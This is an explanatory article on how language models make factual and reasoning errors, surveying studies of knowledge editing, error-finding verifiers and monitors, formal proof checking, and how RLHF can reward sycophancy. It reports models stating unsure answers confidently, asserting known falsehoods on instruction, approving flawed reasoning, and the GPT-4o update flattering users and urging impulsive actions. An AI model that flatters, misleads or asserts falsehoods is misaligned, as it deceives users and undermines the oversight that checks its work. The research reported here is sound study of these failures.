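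Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions answered without search. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. A benchmark that counted only right answers would have shown an improvement. In testing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Such errors look easier to correct than knowledge gaps, because the model only needs to express uncertainty it already has.

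Error rates on everyday requests are much lower with search on. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* gives OpenAI's figures for anonymized ChatGPT requests, with search available and reasoning at its maximum setting. The share of responses with at least one error was 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 6.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Other AI models checked the responses and may have missed errors. The gap between 6.2% and GPT-5's 49% on SimpleQA doesn't measure the benefit of search, because ChatGPT users' questions are mostly easier than the benchmark's.

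Later figures mostly compare models. According to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*, OpenAI found in August 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 68% fewer responses with factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on complex financial, medical and legal questions. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged error. OpenAI picked these conversations because they were likely to produce errors, so the results don't show how often Astra is wrong in normal use.

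Outsiders have trouble checking such results. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complain that OpenAI gives almost no details of its internal hallucination benchmark for Astra and doesn't disclose how many questions it contains.

A model can also lose part of an improvement in factual accuracy when its developer changes something else. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In OpenAI's health tests, average answers became about 12% shorter and the main score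 fell from 50.4 to 48.2, even after an adjustment for length.

### Editing the stored fact

Changing the parameters would correct a fact without a search or any extra text. The obvious method is to fine-tune the model on the correct statement, but Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information lowered hallucination at first and later raised it. *Knowledge editing* is meant to make a smaller change that affects only the fact in question.

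The best-known early method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for where a model stores a fact.

1. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations as it produced "Seattle".
2. They ran the prompt again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", so that the model lost the answer.
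3. They restored the original activations a few at a time and noted which ones brought "Seattle" back.

In GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, the middle layers mattered most, when the model finishes processing the subject's name. Meng and colleagues concluded that part of each of these layers works like a lookup table. It takes in a pattern of numbers that represents the subject (the *key*) and outputs a pattern that carries information about the subject (the *value*).

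In the simplest terms, a grid of parameters *W* turns the key *k* into the value *Wk*. ROME computes a new value *v\** that makes the model give the desired answer, then replaces *W* with

*W′* = *W* + (*v\** − *Wk*)*u*ᵀ

where *u* is a list of numbers chosen so that *u*ᵀ*k* = 1. Multiplying *W′* by the key then gives *Wk* + (*v\** − *Wk*), which is *v\**. The method also chooses *u* to disturb the values for other keys as little as possible. If the subject is the Berlin Wall, the new value leads to 1989 instead of 1991.

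Finding where a fact seems to be stored may be less useful than this suggests. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that this kind of tracing did not reliably identify the best layers to edit. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the developer has found where the model stores the fact.

The larger problem is that other answers depend on the corrected fact. Once the date changes to 1989, the model should also answer that 20 years passed between the Moon landing and the opening of the Wall, and it should name the Wall when asked which famous barrier opened in 1989. ROME changes what the model produces after it processes "Berlin Wall", so a question that gives only the year doesn't trigger the edit. If the model has separately memorized that the Wall opened 22 years after the Moon landing, the edit may not change that statement either.

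Cohen, Biran and colleagues tested whether editing one fact in a model also updates the facts that depend on it in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), using a set of 5,000 edits called RippleEdits. If an edit gives a person a new father, for example, the person's siblings may have to change as well, while unrelated facts should stay the same. The editing methods often failed to make the related changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the parameters, got the best scores.

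A model may fail to give even the edited fact in normal use. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time under realistic conditions, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports. The gap arose mainly because earlier tests fed the model the correct answer word by word as it responded, which also revealed the answer's length. When used to make edits one after another, the methods failed badly by 1,000 edits. Retrieval would be much safer for a company that wanted to correct many thousands of facts.

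Editing also does little to fix context-sensitive errors. The failures on RippleEdits make it harder to separate factual errors from reasoning errors. If an edited model gives the right date but still answers 22, the edit has corrected the fact but not the conclusion that depends on it.

### When the prompt contains something false

Retrieval and editing by prompt depend on the model using the correct information it is given. But models can use false information just as readily, even when they could have solved the problem without it.

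Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, added plausible but wrong equations to 400 math questions. The equations imitated common human mistakes, such as using the wrong number or the wrong operation. The researchers scored each of eight models only on questions it had answered correctly without the false equations. They then repeated the test with an instruction to correct any misinformation. The table shows accuracy for four of the models.

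| Model | No false equations | False equations | False equations and an instruction to correct them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.0% | 85.6% | 88.2% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 96.4% | 56.7% | 69.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.7% | 40.7% | 26.8% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 76.9% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Even with the instruction, accuracy fell 10% to 72% relative to each model's starting level. The instruction helped some models and made others worse. The first column is below 100% because models don't always repeat a correct answer, so for the weaker models, "already answered correctly" is a loose test of knowledge.

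The models' written steps help explain the losses. Without the instruction, models tried to correct the false equations in only 14.5% of cases, and they were about as accurate as when Feng and colleagues told them to follow everything in the prompt. With the instruction, they did not try in 17% of cases, tried and failed in 34.75%, and succeeded in just under half.

Training worked better than instructions. Feng and colleagues found that a correction helped most early in a solution, before later steps had built on the mistake. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 1,054 examples in which the first step corrected the false equation, and its accuracy with false equations rose from 85.6% to 95.7%. The fine-tuned model tried to correct every false equation, and about 80% of its corrections were right.

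However, some of the failures in this study are failures to recognize bad reasoning, not false facts. An equation that adds two dates when it should subtract them, for example, is closer to a bad reasoning step than to a false date. The study also tested old models. In a different test, on questions with a false premise, *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview rejected the premise 80% of the time, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6. Progress isn't uniform, though, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert claims it knew to be false when a developer instructed it to and the harm seemed low.

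A model can get better at reasoning without getting more careful about the information it is given, including which tools are available. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), Yin, Sha and colleagues tested whether models invent tools, such as a search function that the developer hasn't provided, by giving them tasks with either no tool or only irrelevant ones. Models invented tools more often as reinforcement learning improved their reasoning, even when the training consisted of math problems that involved no tools. Asking a model to think step by step instead of answering directly had a similar effect. Training models not to invent tools made them do it less but also made them less useful.

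Inventing a tool contradicts the prompt, so this result doesn't show that reasoning training damages a model's stored facts. OpenAI's experience with GPT-5 suggests that reasoning can reduce errors on ordinary factual questions. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's post accompanying the paper by Kalai and colleagues, reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when it reasons.

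## Finding the wrong step

Finding the wrong step often depends on knowing what earlier steps proved. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model's solution to an olympiad problem. The solution first proved that a set of numbers could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step treated this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. That doesn't follow, because a set containing 1 and −2 meets the first condition but not the second. Someone who read only the later step would see an appeal to a proven result and could easily miss the mistake.

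A wrong step is also harder to notice when the final answer is right, because the most obvious sign of an error is missing. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2024), people with doctoral-level training in mathematics read solutions by 12 open models. Among solutions with right final answers, 3.5% of those to grade-school problems contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% of those to the hardest set of olympiad problems.

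### Locating the first error

In early 2024, models had trouble locating even simple reasoning errors. *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?* (Tyen, 2024) describes a test by a team at Google Research. The team collected chains of thought that PaLM 2, a Google model, had written for five kinds of task, and marked the first logical mistake in each. Labelers without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were, but the best GPT model tested was right only 52.9% of the time.

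Correcting mistakes went better than finding them. The team took the location of the mistake from the labels, had the model rewrite that step eight times with more randomness, picked a version that differed from the original, and let the model continue from there. This corrected more answers than it spoiled. Most of the original answers were wrong, so rewriting almost any step could correct more answers than it could spoil. But rewriting a randomly chosen step corrected fewer answers and spoiled more, so knowing the location helped.

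ProcessBench is a larger and harder test, with 3,400 solutions to math problems. A model has to name the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. Zheng and colleagues chose the earliest error because later steps are hard to classify. If a solution has *x* = 2 when it should be 3, and the algebra after that is correct, each later step is valid but the results are false.

The score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so it is low if either accuracy is low. A model that approves every solution scores 0 because it misses every flawed one. In late 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 61.9.

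People also found the task difficult. The annotators hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Up to five annotators checked each solution, and the team still discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators agreed. Among the solutions kept from the hardest set, the first three annotators agreed on 80.1% of the sound ones but only 47.8% of the flawed ones.

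*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used stronger models' solutions to recent olympiad problems, most of which asked for a proof or another open-ended response. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours labeling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They also marked a step as wrong if it relied on a result without enough justification. The table shows how three models scored in each test on finding a solution's first error. The first model is a *process reward model*, trained to score each step of a solution.

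| Model checking the solution | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 2.5 |

GPT-5 scored highest on Hard2Verify, at 69.7. Its score rose to 75.7 when Pandit and colleagues asked it to judge every step and worked out the first error from those judgments. Giving a model more time to reason also helped, but taking a majority vote among several quick checks barely improved results.

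The weak models failed by approving nearly everything. Llama's published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the sound solutions and located the error in only about 1% of the flawed ones. Another model approved a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equation for one input and then claimed it held for every input.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues suggest in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) that a model may lean toward a verdict before it writes its check. When Qwen3-8B missed an error, it often repeated the faulty calculation instead of redoing it. In one case, it accepted that (*x* − 16 + 100) − 25 equals *x* + 44, although the right result is *x* + 59.

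To test their explanation, Zhou and colleagues recorded the model's activations just before it checked a faulty step. They subtracted the average for checks that missed the error from the average for checks that caught it. Adding this difference to the activations during later checks made the model stricter. It caught more errors but also rejected more sound solutions, so the team had to adjust the strictness for each solution. The experiment shows that activations before the check influence the verdict, but it doesn't rule out that the written check does too.

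### Whether checking is easier than solving

A checker doesn't have to come up with the argument, so checking ought to be easier than solving. Pandit and colleagues found some support for this when they had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own solutions. On most problems, the share of steps each model judged correctly was larger than the share it had written correctly. But this is a low bar, because if 60% of a model's steps are right, a checker that approves every step will also be right 60% of the time. Barkallah and colleagues cite a less encouraging result, in which Gemini Deep Think performed at gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but was only 50% accurate when grading olympiad proofs.

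Checking is easier when the checker is given a specific possible error to assess. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.68 at telling sound solutions to research problems from flawed ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.90 when it was given one proposed error at a time and had to judge whether the objection was serious. A developer could therefore have one model search widely for possible errors and another judge each one, but this would miss any error the first model didn't propose.

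Barkallah and colleagues make a proof easier to check by having a model rewrite it as short blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each block separately. In the olympiad example, the earlier result appears beside the step that misuses it, so the checker can compare the two.

They tested this with GPT-5.4 mini on Hard2Verify, running the check eight times and flagging a step if it failed the check in any run. This found around 90% of the wrong steps. Asking the model to read the original solution eight times found about as many, but with more false alarms. Neither figure can be compared with GPT-5's 69.7, because that score also depends on accepting sound solutions.

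Errors in research papers were much harder to find. The team collected 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors had later corrected. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of these errors. The methods also reported several problems per paper that matched no known error, some of which may have been real.

When GPT-5.5 read 16 AI-written proofs of research problems as written, it found 54% of the errors that expert referees had identified. With the block method, it found 66%. In both cases, about three-quarters of its objections matched a referee's. The sample is small, as the 16 proofs contained only 24 errors.

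Most of these tests use mathematics. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) applies the first-error test to agents that use tools, where a wrong step may be an action instead of a line of a proof.

### Right answers with bad reasoning

A checker can appear to find faulty reasoning when it has only detected a wrong answer. To rule this out, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, took math problems with correct solutions, mostly from grade-school and competition sets, and added a flaw to each solution without changing the final answer. They checked all 1,001 results by hand.

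| Flaw | How the researchers made it | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | Deleted a necessary fact from the question, but not from the solution | 258 |
| Shuffled steps | Put the steps in random order | 259 |
| Missing step | Deleted an essential step from the solution | 228 |
| Circular argument | Had Gemini 3 Flash write a solution that asserts the answer without deriving it | 256 |

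Nine reasoning models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, with 3 reserved for flawless solutions. Sun and colleagues counted a grade as correct if a flawed solution received less than 3. OpenAI's o1 was correct on 25.2% of the solutions, GPT 5 on 51.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 78.9% and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, on 83.4%.

The models did far better when both the reasoning and the answer were wrong, marking down at least 97.4% of such solutions. They also gave full marks to at least 90.5% of sound solutions and solved at least 94.7% of the problems themselves. Gemini 3 Flash had written the wrong-answer solutions, and its style might have helped the graders spot them. Sun and colleagues had it write 240 new ones in the style of the originals, and five models still caught between 88.8% and 99.6% of these.

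Most models detected circular arguments, many failed to detect shuffled steps, and all did poorly on missing steps. In one problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The task is to find how far he rode between the stops. The flawed solution goes from the 40 miles remaining after the first stop to the answer, 25, without subtracting 15. DeepSeek-R1 excused the gap by claiming that the student must have done the subtraction mentally.

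Some teachers would also excuse a missing step. The grading instructions told models to mark down "logical leaps", and one of the six sample grades penalized shuffled steps, but none of the samples had a missing step. The low scores on this flaw may partly reflect a disagreement over how much a solution has to spell out. That explanation works less well for circular arguments. One such solution cited a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" as the reason 20 of a collector's 60 vehicles had to be trucks. GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with an equation that wasn't in the solution.

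Sun and colleagues also recruited 195 American adults. Each attempted three problems and graded nine solutions, using the same scale and sample grades as the models. They solved 80.8% of the problems and correctly graded 74.5% of the solutions with right answers and bad reasoning, a gap of 6.3 percentage points, but their accuracy on missing steps was close to chance.

People's ability to check was therefore much closer to their ability to solve, but Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored higher than they did at checking. The comparison also favored people because they saw only grade-school problems, while the models' set included competition problems, on which the models did worse.

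Sun and colleagues tested three process reward models, which developers train to judge steps, and a fourth model built to give verdicts. The four models caught only 41.6% to 67.8% of the flawed solutions that had right answers. The best, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, caught 93.8% of flawed solutions when the answer was also wrong. It detected 91% of the circular arguments but only 49% of the missing steps.

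Sun and colleagues suggest that these models may give too little weight to earlier steps. A step can look fine by itself even if the step that should have led to it is missing. Another possible cause is that developers often label a step as good if a model can still reach the right answer from there. A strong model can do that even when a step is missing.

### Testing the effect of the answer

The models' chains of thought suggest why they approved bad solutions. They often solved the problem themselves, saw that their answer matched the solution's, and then overlooked or excused the flaw. But a chain of thought may not reflect how a model reached its verdict, so Sun and colleagues tested the effect of the answer directly in four open models, whose activations they could change.

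1. They selected flawed solutions with right answers that the model had approved.
2. They made a copy of each with the final answer raised by one, and recorded the model's activations at the answer as it read the copy.
3. They gave the model the original solution again, replaced its activations at the answer with the recorded ones, and let it write a new verdict.

In the last step, the model received the original text, but its activations at the answer were replaced with those for a wrong answer. The table shows how often this changed the model's verdict, compared with changing the answer in the text or replacing the activations in only one layer.

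| Model | Answer changed in the text | Activations replaced in all layers | Activations replaced in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

The steps were the same in both runs, so the right answer must have helped cause the original approvals. It wasn't the only cause, because the models missed some flaws much more often than others. The test also doesn't prove that the models found the original flaw in the second run, because raising the answer by one makes it conflict with the calculation above it, which gives a grader a new reason to reject the solution.

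### Giving the checker the right answer

Evaluators often give a checking model the correct answer, which makes the model look better at judging reasoning than it is. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, using 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for difficult physics questions. Eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, acted as *monitors*, which read each solution and reported the first error. They did this once without the answer, and once with an answer labeled as known to be correct and a warning that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

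Giving the monitors the correct answer raised their average score for detecting flawed solutions from 0.637 to 0.796, where 0.5 is chance. The share of flawed solutions in which they identified the exact step that was wrong rose less, from 26.1% to 37.9%. A program that only compared final answers would have scored 0.888 for detection, higher than the monitors' average.

Part of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, because the monitors approved 75.7% of the sound solutions, up from 65.5%. The share of errors they caught in solutions with wrong answers also rose by 30 percentage points. In solutions with a right answer but a wrong step, the share fell by 8 points. There were only 24 such solutions, and the uncertainty range is from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3, so the study gives no good evidence of a change in either direction for them.

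Yeadon and colleagues took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the monitors that those answers were correct. The share of these solutions that the monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they were given no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact wrong step without seeing an answer. The monitor approved the solution in 2 of these cases when given the true answer, and in 98 when given the false one.

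Conversely, when the monitors received a false answer that conflicted with a sound solution, they flagged such solutions 58 percentage points more often. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning, although the reference labels marked every step as sound.

False answers also misled better monitors. Claude Fable 5 had the highest detection score without an answer, 0.844, but its rate of flagging flawed solutions fell from 83% to 19% when the false answer matched the solution's. It isn't unreasonable to rely on an answer that is supposed to be correct, but answer keys can be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues found faulty reference answers for 16 of the 99 physics questions they reviewed closely.

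Their study also found errors in 24 (16%) of 154 solutions in which recent models reached the right answer. In 22 of the 24, the argument for the answer still held, because the model later repaired the error, made it in a side remark, or got a number slightly wrong without affecting the conclusion.

The other two solutions reached the correct answer by luck. One question was whether the frequency of a violin's vibration would go up or down when the player fitted a mute. The model correctly answered "down", but it had argued about the vibration's strength instead.

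These counts include false statements about physics as well as invalid inferences, so they don't measure reasoning errors alone. Locating the errors also required judgment. When the physicists and a separate panel of AI models both named a wrong step in a solution, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time.

### When repeated attempts agree

If nobody has the right answer, a developer can ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning. But this method gives no warning if the attempts all make the same error.

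*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* measures this with a *collision index*, the chance that two wrong answers picked at random from the same model's attempts at a problem are identical. If there are *n* wrong answers, and *n*ₐ of them give the particular answer *a*, the index is

*C* = the sum, over all wrong answers *a*, of *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) ÷ *n*(*n* − 1)

Suppose a model answers the Moon landing question eight times and gets it wrong five times. If three of the wrong answers are 22, one is 30 and one is 31, the index is (3 × 2) ÷ (5 × 4) = 0.3. If four are 22 and one is 30, it is (4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 4) = 0.6. In the second case, 22 has four votes and the right answer, 20, has three, so a vote would pick 22.

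Turning reasoning on raised the index in all ten of the comparisons mentioned earlier, by a median of 0.13. The comparisons used two sizes of Qwen3 on five benchmarks, with eight attempts at each problem and the same parameters whether reasoning was on or off. For the smaller model on a set of competition problems, the index rose from 0.379 to 0.509. Several of the individual differences are uncertain, so the main evidence is that all ten were increases.

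Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of problems on which they got fewer than half of their attempts right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. Repeated errors can harm a vote most on these problems. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and the study found no measurable overall loss from voting. Agreement remained a fairly good guide to which answers were right, though slightly less so with reasoning on.

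Checking for agreement is still a poor way to detect faulty reasoning, because this kind of vote compares only final answers. If all eight attempts use the argument from decades and answer 20, they agree perfectly.

### When a computer checks the proof

Finding a wrong step is much easier if the argument is written in a formal language such as Lean, in which every statement has one precise meaning. A program checks that each step follows from the stated premises and results already proved, so nobody has to judge whether the argument sounds convincing. If a step doesn't follow, the program rejects the proof, even if the conclusion is correct.

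In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about how many additions and multiplications certain calculations require. Scott Aaronson noted that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs came with Lean versions. A computer could therefore check a long argument on a problem that researchers had failed to solve for decades.

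Lean would also catch the kinds of flaw that Sun and colleagues introduced. It rejects a proof that uses a missing premise, cites a result before proving it, or assumes its own conclusion. It also rejects a proof with a missing step, unless its automatic tools can fill the gap.

For arguments of this kind, reasoning errors are *easier* to find than factual errors. Given the premises that the landing was in 1969 and the Wall opened in 1991, Lean will confirm that the difference is 22 years. It can check the subtraction but cannot detect that 1991 is the wrong year.

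Lean also doesn't check whether a formal statement matches what its writer meant. In Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. Someone who entered the two years in the wrong order could get a valid proof that 1969 − 1989 = 0 and report that no time had passed. A person still has to compare the formal statement with the original question, but this is usually much less work than checking the whole proof.

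Barkallah and colleagues note that translating a result into Lean can take experts months or years, even with AI assistance, and that Lean's libraries still lack much of the material that modern research relies on. Their block method is meant for proofs that nobody has translated, but it relies on a model's judgment and can't guarantee that a proof is correct.

Much everyday reasoning has no agreed formal version. In the medication reviews that Normand and colleagues audited, the model advised a frail 80-year-old woman to restart every heart drug she had stopped. To check that advice in Lean, someone would first have to write down as premises how to weigh her frailty against the guideline, which is what the model got wrong.

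## Rating whole answers: how human preferences can reward bad reasoning

In RLHF, developers train a model on people's choices between whole answers. They don't have to ask anyone to find the wrong step, so bad reasoning counts against an answer only if the people choosing notice it and care about it.

### From choices to a reward

Developers fit the reward model to many choices between two answers, and it gives each answer a single score. They then train the language model toward high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

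The usual way to fit the scores is the Bradley–Terry formula. If *d* is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, then

probability that a person prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ)

where *e* is about 2.718. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, then *d* is 1 and the probability is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.37) = 0.73, so about 73 out of 100 people should pick A. If 90 out of 100 actually pick A, fitting widens the gap between the scores to about 2.2.

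Even a slight preference can have a large effect once training begins. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes this for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In an idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e* raised to the power β × score, then rescales the probabilities so that they add to 100%. β measures how hard training pushes toward high scores.

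Suppose a user says the Berlin Wall opened in 1991. Before RLHF, the model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user the other 80%. If 60% of raters prefer the answer that agrees, its score will be 0.41 higher than the correction's. After training, the model will agree 27% of the time if β is 1, and 65% of the time if β is 5. If 60% of raters prefer the correction instead, the model will agree only 3% of the time when β is 5.

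### What a single score leaves out

Suppose a rater knows that the answer to the Moon landing question is 20. One model answer misdates the fall of the Wall to 1991, subtracts correctly and gets 22. Another uses the argument from decades and gets 20. The rater will probably pick the second, and training will then make the argument from decades more likely. The rater's choice doesn't show that the rejected answer's reasoning was sound and only its date was wrong.

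A reward model can infer some of this from thousands of comparisons. If raters consistently reject answers with false dates, it can learn to give such answers low scores. It can learn to penalize invalid steps in the same way, but only if raters notice them, even when the final answer is correct.

Noticing an invalid step takes more work than checking a date, because the rater has to think the argument through instead of looking something up.

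Careful fact-checking doesn't solve this. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters used online research, and sometimes an AI assistant, to classify each sentence of an answer as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed. Raters using this method on the argument from decades would find nothing wrong, because every sentence in it is true.

A rater who can't tell which argument is better usually still has to pick one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people often answer questions on which they have no real opinion, and that a single reward score discards information about whether raters disagreed. The warning is about values and tastes, but it applies equally to raters who guess which proof is valid.

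### Confident wording

Raters who can't easily judge the content of an answer may go by its tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this on the chatbots of the time. They told models to answer cautiously or authoritatively, or gave no instruction about tone. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the answers without seeing the instructions. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers marked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

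The table shows the share of answers in which each group found an error. "Inconsistency" here means misrepresenting something in the user's request, such as an article the model had to summarize.

| Instruction about tone | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency, crowdworkers | Inconsistency, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
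| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

When models were told to write authoritatively, the researchers found factual errors in more answers than they did without that instruction, but crowdworkers found them in only half as many as they had without it. Crowdworkers went from finding factual errors about a fifth as often as the researchers to less than a tenth as often. For inconsistency, the ratio fell from about a third to about a seventh.

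Crowdworkers missed most factual errors, even though their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, so they probably spent less than three minutes on each pair. That is enough time to look up a date, but probably not to check the dozens of claims that two long answers can contain.

The study is weaker evidence about reasoning errors. The closest category it measured, answers that contradict themselves, was rare whatever the tone. The researchers were also testing their own hypothesis, so they weren't neutral judges.

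In a separate experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark errors and another rate overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less, so a reward model trained on such ratings would penalize them only weakly.

Newer reward models have similar biases, and some of these biases are stronger than people's. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human raters and found that the models favored jargon and vague statements more than the raters did. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists other known biases, including those toward overconfidence, length and invented supporting details, and argues that correcting just one can push training toward the others.

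### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument or a math solution when the user said they liked it, and more negative feedback when the user said they disliked it, even though the reasoning was the same. Users were therefore least likely to hear about flaws in the arguments they favored.

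To find out whether human choices encouraged this, the team had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of human preferences. They used 23 features of the answers to predict which answer in each pair people had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But people also favored truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability that an answer was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

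The team also tested 266 misconceptions by having a model write convincing answers that agreed with each one and comparing these with truthful answers. Crowdworkers without internet access usually preferred a truthful answer that explained the mistake, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. When the truthful answer gave no explanation, the reward model scored the false one higher 95% of the time across all misconceptions. This was a severe test, because the team had picked the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts at each false answer.

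Preferring agreement can be correct, because users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) accounted for this when they reexamined HH-RLHF and two other datasets. A model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one.

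| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, people preferred agreement more when a factual claim was valid than they did overall, which is reasonable and weakens the idea that raters simply like flattery. But users of Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can compare two models' answers, strongly preferred answers that endorsed mistaken moral and interpersonal claims. Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values, showed a slight preference against such answers. The choice of raters and their instructions may therefore matter as much as any general human weakness for flattery.

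A small average preference can still be harmful if training amplifies it. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement higher than correction, and that the difference in scores predicted which way a model's behavior would drift.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

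The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Tests before the release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. The users' approval wasn't an independent check, because OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on the same kind of approval.

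The episode is good evidence that user feedback can contribute to sycophancy in a widely used product. It is weaker evidence about paid raters, who can take time to check an answer and have no personal stake in it. OpenAI also hasn't shown how much of the change came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

### Whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people

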